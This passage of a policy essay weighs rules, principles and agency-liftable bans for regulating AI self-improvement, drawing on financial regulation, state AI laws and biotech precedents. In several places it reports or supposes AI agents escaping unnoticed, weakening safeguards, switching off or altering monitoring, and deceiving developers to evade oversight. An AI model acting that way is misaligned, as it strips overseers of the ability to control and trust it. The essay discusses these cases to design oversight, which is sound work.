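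Regulators rarely rely on principles alone. The FSA's rulebook still ran to several thousand pages, and Black favours a combination in which detailed rules support the principles and the principles cover firms that exploit gaps in the rules. The FSA also approved some guidance written by industry groups. A firm that followed the guidance could cite it as a defence against enforcement, but the FSA would not punish a firm simply for departing from it. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, which would give cautious developers some certainty and leave others free to try a better safeguard.

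All this depends on conditions that may be hard to meet. Black argues that regulators and firms need to work closely together and trust each other, that firms must want to do more than the minimum, and that regulators must explain their goals clearly and enforce them predictably. Principles can strengthen trust, but they work only if a good deal of it already exists.

Trust matters because a principle leaves the firm to work out what "fair" or "safe" requires, and the regulator may later disagree. If the regulator punishes every honest mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will lose their purpose. But if the regulator never punishes anyone, firms will stop taking the principles seriously.

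A detailed rule is more useful than a broad standard against a reluctant firm. An inspector can tell a factory what size its fire doors must be, but she would have to argue about what "a safe system of work" requires. A company's own compliance staff have the same difficulty with their managers. In a survey Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said a significant hurdle was that their boards did not fully accept or understand compliance. Black also warns that when staff treat compliance as a risk to manage, they can start to ask whether the firm will get away with something instead of whether it is right. An AI company's safety team could similarly struggle to defend a standard like "adequate safeguards" in the week before a release.

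The financial crisis showed the danger of misplaced trust. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, recounts how the FSA had checked that banks had proper procedures and reporting lines, but left business decisions to their managers. Its staff were supposed to monitor the bank Northern Rock closely and continuously, but they did so remotely and only occasionally, while the FSA as a whole believed they were doing much more. Hector Sants of the FSA concluded that a "principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

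The FSA then became much more sceptical. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began to question the judgement of senior managers as well as their procedures. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts at financial firms and rejected 25.

Black does not conclude that principles had failed. Part of the problem may have been that the FSA was not principles-based enough. Even before the crisis, it had enforced its fairness principle strictly in consumer finance. Firms had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff and show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from designing a product to paying commission on it. When firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as evidence, the FSA replied that people could be satisfied with an unsuitable product because they couldn't judge it. The FSA did not supervise the big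 banks' wholesale business this way, partly because London was competing for that business and politicians wanted "light touch" regulation.

AI self-improvement is closer to wholesale banking than to consumer finance, because customers cannot see it and governments compete over it. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A regulator under such pressure could easily keep its written principles but stop asking difficult questions. Anyone who proposes principles for AI therefore has to explain who will supervise compliance, and how closely.

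### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating frontier AI in stages. The paper covers frontier AI in general, so applying its proposal to self-improvement is an inference. At first, lawmakers would require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing the risks from their systems to an acceptable level. Some duties could be specific rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

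Regulators and independent third parties would supervise developers closely during this period. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to submit a "safety case" before it deploys a new system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have the power to investigate developers and correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Outside evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies followed their own safety policies.

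At the same time, governments would urgently hire people with the expertise to judge a safety case themselves. As these people learned which practices worked, regulators could turn more of the principles into rules. Only frontier developers would face this oversight, because most AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks.

The main reason to wait is that a premature rule can require the wrong thing. Schuett and colleagues use the example of training data. Removing dangerous material can make a model safer, but nobody yet understands all the ways a dataset can cause harm, so a very specific requirement could be useless or even harmful. Similarly, for self-improvement, a rule that a person must approve every change to a company's code would have seemed sensible in 2024. By 2026, when agents were outpacing Anthropic's reviewers, tired staff might have approved everything.

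In practice, the sequence could begin with a duty to keep effective control of any AI system that does AI research. Each developer would have to show the regulator which agents could start a training run, who monitored them and what would happen if an agent switched off the monitoring. After comparing several such plans, the regulator might notice that monitoring failed wherever agents could change the software that ran it. It could then write a rule that agents must have no access to that software. (This example is invented, but it shows how a principle could produce a rule that nobody would have thought to write at the beginning.)

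Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later becoming more principle-based. They would favour more rules for AI if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the frontier companies could devise them equally well, or if legal certainty were a key aim. The rules might specify permitted training methods, forbidden capabilities or a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes a rule of this kind, a cap on training runs.

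### The limits that already exist

AI companies wrote the most detailed graduated limits themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each include thresholds for AI that does AI research. In their 2025 versions, these were roughly as follows:

| Company | Threshold | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Protect the model better against theft, and explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals |
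| Anthropic, upper | A model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Protect it against theft by governments, at a minimum |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Apply stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent surpassed human research scientists, or AI made a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards |
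| Google DeepMind, lower | AI had substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Apply stronger security, and review a safety case before using the model widely inside Google |
| Google DeepMind, upper | A model could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Apply still stronger security, with the same review |

All of these thresholds cover AI that a company uses only internally, because they depend on what a model can do for research, not on whether outsiders can buy it. This is an important advantage over a law that applies only to released products, since an AI system can help build its successor without being released.

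The duties fit the danger less well, because much of what the thresholds require is protection against theft. Good security would stop a rival government from copying a model that could automate research, but it would do little to stop the model's owner from losing control of it. Anthropic's written explanation and Google DeepMind's safety case deal with control more directly, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is the only one in the table that requires a halt.

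Some thresholds are also much easier to measure than others. A company could, with effort, estimate whether progress had taken a fifth of the usual time, but whether a model is as useful as "a very capable engineer" is a matter of opinion, and the company makes that judgment. In 2026, Anthropic itself judged that it had met a threshold in its policy. A company can also rewrite its policy, so these limits are weaker than law even when they are worded precisely.

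State laws have begun to make such policies compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Like the EU's AI Act, which presumes that models above a certain amount of computing carry systemic risk, it uses a number to determine whom to regulate. It is much less specific about what those companies must do. Companies choose their own capability thresholds, but they must publish a safety framework that explains how they set them and what safeguards they apply, and they must then follow that framework.

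SB 53 clearly covers AI used only inside a company. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The company must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count as an incident even when nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. But a company does not need anyone's permission to let its agents work on a successor.

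New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, so it probably treats internal use in much the same way. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, however. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. AI companies also promised to use outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, but a promise protects the public less than a statute does if a company changes its mind.

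Auditors could be especially valuable for internal AI, since they can examine work that no customer sees. But if they check only whether a company followed its framework, they would have to approve a company that had set its thresholds very high and stayed below them. Auditors who could also judge whether the thresholds were adequate would be doing part of the job that Schuett and colleagues want regulators to do.

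The state laws resemble what scholars call meta-regulation, in which a regulator supervises a firm's internal systems instead of directing its conduct. Black sees a weakness in this approach because a firm designs those systems mainly for its own ends, such as profit. If those ends always matched the regulator's, regulation would be unnecessary. Casar similarly objects to voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry", he told reporters, according to Roll Call. SB 53 addresses only part of this complaint, because it requires companies to keep their commitments but still lets them decide what to commit to.

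### Whether the assumptions still hold

Schuett and colleagues base their proposal on seven assumptions and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if any of them is wrong. The right-hand column below applies these assumptions to AI self-improvement by inference from the events of 2025 and 2026.

| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Holds |
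| Many safety practices are still immature | Holds |
| Frontier developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly holds |
| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Holds, especially for information |
| Regulators can assess companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful for the most capable successors |
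| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for large companies |

The incidents at OpenAI, where some agents escaped unnoticed and others weakened safeguards, strongly support the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature. So does Anthropic's difficulty transferring its agents' supervision method to full-scale models.

Supporters of a ban can use the same evidence. If nobody knows which safeguards work, a developer cannot know how to meet a duty to use adequate ones, and an honest regulator might have to refuse every project. The best reply is that an agent that watches a training run for faults needs much less control than one that designs a successor, and companies already know how to limit what a monitoring agent can change. A graduated scheme could allow monitoring with few conditions. It could also set requirements for successor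 design that nobody can yet meet, which would in effect ban that work until people knew which safeguards were adequate.

Developers probably remain the best source of new safety methods, but their lead over outsiders may be smaller than it was in 2024. Many universities could afford to repeat Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models if they had access to similar models. Intology built Locus on a model it had not trained. But outsiders cannot easily study how an unreleased model behaves inside a company's own systems, which is where AI self-improvement happens.

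Developers' incentives also clearly conflict with the public interest. OpenAI's chief scientist has asked governments for mandatory safety rules, and he would have less need to if competition rewarded caution. Schuett and colleagues concede that this conflict could support either principles or rules, because companies may abuse the freedom that principles give them but may also obey detailed rules in ways that defeat the rules' purpose. The FSA's experience suggests that principles are more dangerous than rules where supervision is weak, and perhaps safer where it is strong.

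Governments have gained some expertise since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has technical staff who test frontier models. Getting information is harder, because a regulator that depended on OpenAI's reports could not have learned of the agents' escape before OpenAI did. Inspectors working in the company's offices, with their own access to its monitoring records, might have learned of it sooner.

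The weakest assumption, at least for self-improvement, is that regulators can assess safety practices more easily than they can write rules for them. This is reasonable for many ordinary safeguards. An inspector could plant examples of bad behaviour and see whether a company's monitoring detected them, even if she couldn't have designed the monitoring herself. But a safety case for training a successor would have to predict what the successor could do, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can do with confidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle whether they are right, since it did not try to predict what a particular future model could do. If they are right, counting computing operations is easier than judging a safety case, even though the count is a crude measure of danger.

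A regulator could reduce this difficulty by approving only small steps. Inspectors would have less to predict if each successor were only slightly more capable than a system they had already examined. This would work well if capabilities grew smoothly, but they may not. A change in the surrounding software can produce a jump without a new model, as happened with Locus.

Large developers, with their millions of customers, can handle legal uncertainty more easily than smaller companies can. Kennedy observed that professional commodity dealers can master very technical legal forms, while poor consumers often cannot. A small AI research company would be somewhere in between. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts such companies from its heaviest duties, although a small company could still find a dangerous method of self-improvement.

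The proposal also depends on an eighth assumption, that regulators will learn which safeguards work before the systems that need them become too capable to control. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks within months, whereas Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028. If agents keep improving at anything like that rate, the first audit reports will describe safeguards for systems much more capable than those lawmakers had in mind when they passed the law.

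## The case for a ban that an agency can lift

Under graduated limits, AI agents go on improving while regulators learn which safeguards work. A ban that an agency can lift instead bars AI systems from building their successors until the agency has examined and approved the project, or the safeguards for a whole class of projects. Developers therefore have to wait if the regulators are slow.

People who take this middle view want a rule that bans the work by default and an agency that can use its judgement to grant exemptions. Everyone would know what they may not do without permission, so most developers would never have to argue about what "adequate safeguards" means. Only those who apply for an exemption would be judged against a standard, and they would get their answer before they start. Since a ban that is too broad is easier to fix than one that is too narrow, as Schauer's guide-dog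 example suggested, lawmakers could deliberately make the ban too broad and let the agency exempt harmless projects.

### Four ways out of a ban

Lawmakers can allow exceptions to a ban in several ways. One is a rebuttable presumption, an assumption that holds until someone disproves it. For example, a law could presume that any training run directed by AI agents is dangerous, but allow the run if the developer proves that it isn't.

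With an approval route, the conduct stays illegal until an agency approves it, so the ban remains in place if the agency is too overworked to act. American drug law originally had the opposite default. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could generally sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected within 60 days, so an overworked agency let drugs through. Since 1962 the manufacturer has had to wait for approval and supply substantial evidence that the drug works.

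People do not have to apply for an exemption, because lawmakers choose the permitted cases in advance. The July 2026 US policy on dangerous pathogen research exempts purely computational work from its prohibition unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person (United States Government, 2026). A scientist may design a new microbe on a computer, but the policy applies once she proposes to make it. People who rely on an exemption judge for themselves whether they qualify, and usually have to defend that judgement if an official later disagrees.

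Finally, a ban can expire. The American ban on assault weapons ended in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. By contrast, a ban that lasts "until safeguards exist" continues if nobody acts, although it also sounds temporary.

| Device | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The developer, by disproving the danger | The ban applies |
| Approval route | The developer, by applying, and then the agency | The ban applies, unless silence counts as approval |
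| Exemption | Lawmakers, in advance | The exempt work is already legal |
| Expiry on a date | Lawmakers, by renewing the ban | The ban ends |
| Expiry on a condition | Whoever must certify that the condition holds | The ban continues |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an agency reviews a plan to let AI agents design a large successor, and experts on both sides admit that they cannot predict what it will be able to do. With the same evidence, the agency would refuse the project if the developer had to prove it safe, but allow it if the agency had to prove it dangerous.

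If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can make such predictions with confidence, a strict burden of proof on developers would make a liftable ban as severe as a flat one for large successors, at least for now. But the agency could approve smaller projects immediately, and larger ones once prediction improved, without a new statute.

A refusal is also less final than an approval, because the developer can apply again. If an agency wrongly approved a certain dangerous project 5% of the time, and each review were independent, a developer that applied every month for a year would have a 46% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95^12). If it could apply only every six months, the chance would be about 10%. Real reviews would not be independent, since officials would remember the project, so the first figure is probably too high. But limiting repeat applications would be an easy way to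 reduce the risk.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a ban of this kind, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan reported on 29 September 2026 that Khanna planned to introduce it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026), published the same day, described the bill both as forthcoming and as being introduced. Stan had not seen the text, so the details here come from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC.

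The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity.

That condition could mean two things. If the agency approves self-improvement in general once its safety rules are ready, the ban ends and developers proceed under those rules. If the agency approves each project separately, the ban remains and every developer needs permission. The first resembles graduated limits with a delayed start, and only the second would keep the burden of proof on developers permanently. The summary does not make clear which one Khanna intends.

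It also does not define recursive self-improvement. Without a definition, the ban would be a standard rather than a rule. Deciding what the bill forbids would take judgement, as deciding what to permit already does, and developers would lose the certainty that the ban is supposed to give them. The part about shutdown controls is clearer. An engineer can usually tell whether a model has changed the software that switches it off, though she might disagree with a regulator about whether a monitoring program counts as "containment". The same question would arise over the two OpenAI agents that weakened safeguards in 2026.

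Khanna's bill would give the agency more information than an ordinary licensing office has. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, which would license the training and deployment of models. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would give insurers a reason to examine the risks. Khanna told CNBC that he based the bill on talks with AI safety non-profits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work.

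The agency does not yet exist. If Congress passed the ban but failed to fund the agency, or the agency never finished its rules, the temporary ban would become permanent without anyone having decided to make it so.

### The European presumption

The European Union already uses a rebuttable presumption to impose duties on AI developers, though not to ban anything. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

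A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception whose particular characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. It has to substantiate this argument, and the duties apply if the Commission is not persuaded.

The Commission can also correct the opposite error by designating a model that falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer may ask it to reconsider such a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. So most cases need only a check against the threshold, and both the Commission and the developer can challenge the result when the threshold misclassifies a model.

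Lawmakers expected the number to become outdated. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to about 10^24 after two years to catch models of the same ability. An agency with delegated power could make changes at that pace, which a legislature would struggle to do by passing new statutes.

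To turn this into a ban on self-improvement, lawmakers would need to add a second condition to the computing threshold, such as whether AI agents chose the training methods. They could then forbid any run that met both conditions unless the developer rebutted the presumption of danger. Wrongly accepting a rebuttal would have much greater consequences than in Europe, where a developer that wins its argument avoids some paperwork and testing.

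### How exceptions blur a rule

The main objection to all these devices is that exceptions will multiply until the rule rarely applies. Carol Rose, a scholar of property law, described how this happens in *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988). She called clear rules "crystals" and vague, case-by-case standards "mud", and argued that property law keeps moving back and forth between the two.

Mortgages are one of her examples. Under the early common law, a borrower transferred his land to the lender and got it back if he repaid the debt on a fixed day. If he was late, he lost the land, even if it was worth far more than the debt. Judges in the courts of equity found this too harsh and began letting late borrowers repay and recover their land. But then a lender could not be sure when the land was finally his, so the courts developed foreclosure, which set a last date for repayment. Lenders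 also wrote new kinds of contract to avoid the uncertainty, and judges and legislatures then softened those contracts.

In Rose's account, crisp rules become vague when they impose a large loss on someone for a small mistake, especially if a shrewder party stands to gain. People then cannot plan and disputes multiply, so lenders or legislators make the law crisp again, until the next hard cases appear.

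An AI ban would face hard cases from its first year. Suppose a hospital group wants to use AI agents to improve a diagnostic model, which would take slightly more computing than the law allows. The agency approves it because the model only reads scans. A company with a broader medical model then asks for the same treatment, and so does one whose general-purpose model would be useful to doctors. Each request differs only slightly from the last. After fifty decisions, a developer could no longer learn what the law allows from the statute alone and would have to read the agency's files.

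Rose's cycle also suggests that this need not be permanent, since people who suffer under vague standards eventually demand clear rules. That is some comfort in property law, where people lose houses and money during a bad phase. Someone who fears losing control of AI would say that the demand for a clear rule may come only after a disaster, when it is too late to help. It is easier to judge whether exceptions grow in this way, and how lawmakers respond, by looking at existing bans on technologies that have since changed.

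### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress told the FDA not to approve any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. This ban, called the Delaney clause after Congressman James Delaney of New York, applied regardless of the dose or how useful the additive was. Congress soon passed a similar clause for dyes.

Chemists who had typically measured parts per million then learned to detect parts per billion, and sometimes per trillion. Toxicologists also tested more substances on animals at high doses and found more that caused tumours. As a result, the same wording could now require a complete ban on a substance that nobody would have noticed in food in 1958.

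Regulators tried to create an exception for trivial risks. The FDA approved the dye Orange No. 17 after estimating a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency because Congress had allowed no such exception. In 1992 another appeals court also ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had tried to allow tiny pesticide residues in processed food.

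The clause may even have made food less safe. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed out that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk off the market while older and more dangerous ones remained in use. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them. Congress had already been unwilling to apply the clause to saccharin. When the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener in 1977, Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and then kept extending the suspension.

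Judges refused to loosen this clear rule, so the hard cases went to Congress, which loosened it for those cases. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism did not occur in humans.

A law against any use of AI in building a successor would probably follow the same path. The same wording that would have affected almost nobody in 2021 would have covered most of Anthropic's engineering by 2026. An approval route might have prevented this under the Delaney clause, since an agency could have allowed the trivial cases one at a time.

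The Delaney clause became too strict as chemistry improved, and the companies that lost sales had strong reason to complain to Congress. A ban based on a fixed computing limit would instead become too lax as algorithms improved, and no company would lose money as a result. The history therefore suggests that people will challenge limits that are too strict, but it gives no reason to expect the same for limits that have become too weak.

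### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory lasted much longer without serious trouble. An American ethics board proposed 14 days in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock did the same in 1984. Parliament made it law in 1990. At about 14 days the "primitive streak" appears, the first sign of the body's main axis, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People disagreed deeply about when an embryo acquires moral importance, but any inspector could check whether one had been grown for more than 14 days.

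For decades the limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists who wanted to study the next stage of development, when many pregnancies fail, now had a practical reason to object.

Five years later, in May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the culture of human embryos past 14 days from the list of prohibited work in its guidelines. It called for public discussion and said that where the public supported such research and the law allowed it, a specialised review could consider whether a particular project justified exceeding the limit. This replaced a flat professional ban with something close to a ban that reviewers could lift. The guidelines could not change national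 law, so British scientists who relied on them to exceed 14 days would still have committed a crime.

By 2023 scientists had also built structures from stem cells that resembled embryos of about 14 days, without fertilising an egg. A law that counts the days since fertilisation does not obviously cover these structures.

A ban is politically easier to pass when nobody can yet do what it forbids. The closest equivalent in AI is a system that designs and trains its successor with no human help, which Anthropic says does not yet exist. Lawmakers could ban only such systems while giving up little at first, and the ban would be in place before companies had built their businesses around them. Lawmakers have already missed this chance with agents that write code or run experiments.

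But the 14-day limit on embryo research uses a unit that is the same in every laboratory, and competition between laboratories does not make embryos develop faster. AI law has no comparable unit for a system's independence. The 14-day rule was also in place for some thirty years before the science reached the limit, while AI research agents improve markedly within months.

### Gain-of-function research

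Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes dangerous viruses or bacteria spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to help scientists prepare for natural mutations. American policy on it has changed repeatedly since two experiments on bird flu became public in 2011:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused funding for certain work on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses |
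| 2017 | Replaced the pause with review of individual projects |
| May 2024 | Published a broader review policy, due to start on 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Ordered a new pause and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy |
| 20 July 2026 | Prohibited funding for "dangerous" work and set up a single review board for borderline projects |

Even the first pause had an uncertain boundary. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) recounts a dispute over a study that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics thought the pause should have covered the study, while others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers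 had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly agreed that the study fell outside the pause. Officials could decide that the rule did not apply, so they did not have to grant an exception.

Only one department, Health and Human Services, set up a process under the 2017 review system. The 2024 policy was meant to improve on that system, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter control, gave it an A minus for being clearer and more specific (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The day before the policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In that order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. Wolinetz (2024) had told the Senate a year earlier that each policy responded to the threat people perceived at the time,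 but that none was hasty.

The second pause was quicker. The NIH gave institutions 12 days, until 30 June 2025, to search their research portfolios for dangerous work (Elliott, 2025). The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but Reason (2025) found in mid-September that the deadline had passed with nothing published. The policy appeared more than ten months late.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. But the work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which, according to a footnote, readers should weigh against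 the benefits of developing medical treatments. The definition therefore contains its own exception, since a researcher who expects her experiment to lead to a vaccine can argue that it is not "dangerous" research.

The United States Government describes this as a move from lists to a "risk-based approach". In legal theory's terms, the policy became both more prohibitive and more like a standard. From Rose's cycle, we would expect a crisp rule after years of case-by-case review, but the new ban consists largely of vague standards. Lipsitch was less impressed than in 2024. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

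Borderline projects go to an independent board, which should normally answer within 90 days. The board judges whether a project falls in the prohibited category and can recommend funding only if it does not. Agency heads may ask for an answer within 30 days in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security. An AI law would need to define the national security ground very tightly, because almost every frontier developer could claim it.

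Some of the policy's other provisions would suit AI better. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls into either the prohibited or the borderline category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a project unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited work, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The same duty could apply when an AI agent does something unapproved during a training run.

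The projects paused in 2025 will remain on hold until the NIH sets its own requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, reports that there are 40 of these projects and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports oversight but says that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the society says that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

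The history supports two opposite worries about Khanna's bill. Officials may narrow the ban through its definition, as critics believe happened with the Wuhan study, or they may keep harmless work banned because nobody has finished the procedure for allowing it. A firm deadline for the agency would reduce the second danger, as long as missing it did not count as approval. Lawmakers could also exempt work on small models from the start, so that a delay affected only large projects.

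The comparison is weakest on enforcement. The American government controls pathogen research mainly by funding it, and the 2026 policy does not prohibit wholly private work. Frontier AI developers fund their own research, so a ban on federal funding would hardly affect them, and Congress would have to pass a law to restrict them. AI agents, unlike pathogens, could also take part in the review. A company would probably have its agents prepare much of its application, including the evidence that those same agents could safely build a successor, so the agency would need some evidence that the agents had not produced.

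## Which mistakes cost more

Any limit on AI self-improvement will sometimes stop a harmless project or allow a dangerous one, and the losses from these two mistakes can differ enormously. Stopping a harmless project loses whatever it would have achieved, while allowing a dangerous one could lead to anything from a week of repairs to a permanent loss of control. Error costs are the total losses from both kinds of mistake. Lawyers have argued about them most in antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses.

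### Mistakes in antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the "rule of reason", which is a standard despite its name, since the court weighs all the circumstances. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm. For example, rivals who fix prices can't defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair.

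In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) asked which way judges should lean when they know they will often be wrong. A judge typically sees a new business practice that has hurt a competitor. The company using it may be unable to explain why it works, because companies try dozens of practices and keep the ones that succeed. Forbidding the practice then looks safe, since nobody has shown what it is good for.

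Easterbrook thought this was a mistake because a wrong prohibition tends to last. Every other company has to give up the practice too. Later defendants deny that they used it instead of explaining its benefits, so judges rarely hear the evidence that might change their minds. But if a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, the monopolist's high prices eventually attract competitors. That can take a long time, but the harm shrinks without further court action. He therefore wanted courts to lean towards permission, although he accepted that the flat rule against plain price-fixing appeared to do good.

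The US Supreme Court reconsidered another flat rule in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Since 1911 it had been illegal per se for a manufacturer and a shop to agree on a minimum resale price. Leegin, which made Brighton belts, refused to supply shops that discounted its goods. When a Texas shop called Kay's Kloset cut its Brighton prices by 20%, Leegin stopped supplying it, and the shop's owner sued. The trial judge refused to hear Leegin's economist because under a per se rule the benefits of the policy were irrelevant. Leegin lost, and the court ordered it to pay almost $4 million.

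The Supreme Court sided with Leegin by five votes to four and moved minimum resale prices to case-by-case review. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that these agreements can help customers as well as harm them. A shop that pays for trained staff and demonstrations may lose its sales to a discounter down the road, whose customers got their advice for free. A minimum price prevents this, but it can also help shops or manufacturers to run a cartel. In Kennedy's view, courts should use a per se rule only after considerable experience with a practice, and only if they can confidently predict that they would condemn it in almost every case. It wasn't enough that the rule was cheap to apply. (Scalia, who had argued for a law of rules, joined the majority.)

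Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, agreed that minimum prices sometimes help and sometimes harm, but he asked how often each happens and how easily a court can tell the difference. He answered that courts can do so "not very easily," and he expected judges and juries to make a considerable number of mistakes. He would have kept the old rule, partly because businesses had relied on it for almost a century.

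A flat ban on AI self-improvement would fail Kennedy's test. No regulator has long experience with it, and much of the research work AI agents do, such as watching training runs for faults, is probably harmless. But antitrust courts gain their experience from cases in which the harm is limited, such as customers overpaying for belts for some years. Supporters of a ban can fairly object that nobody should learn about losing control of AI by letting it happen. Breyer's questions are easier to apply to AI because they apply to harms of any size.

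### Which mistakes correct themselves

Easterbrook's preference for permission depends on the harm fading over time. If people lost control of an AI system, market competition would not undo the harm. A mistaken ban can be repealed, though the Delaney clause covered pesticide residues for 38 years before Congress exempted them. His reasoning therefore supports prohibition for the worst harms, but it still supports permission for smaller ones. When engineers notice a bug that an agent introduced, they fix it, and a law that forbade the agent's work to prevent such bugs would probably do more damage than the bugs.

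His point about lost evidence also holds. A ban on letting agents design a successor would prevent anyone from finding out which of those projects would have been safe. *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* extends his argument to new products and business methods, which economists first tended to explain as attempts at monopoly and only later recognised as useful.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a similar case in comments to the White House science office. It wants agencies to apply existing laws to AI while they collect evidence, to keep the "option value" of waiting until they know more. Its model is a 2004 law on private human spaceflight, which barred most safety rules for the craft until 2023 unless a serious incident happened first. The law did require companies to warn passengers of the risks and get their consent. ICLE credits it with helping to create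 an industry that now has reusable rockets.

This precedent applies poorly to AI systems that might escape control. A spacecraft accident kills people who accepted the risk, and investigators can study the wreckage before the next launch. Waiting for a serious incident makes sense only if people can still act afterward.

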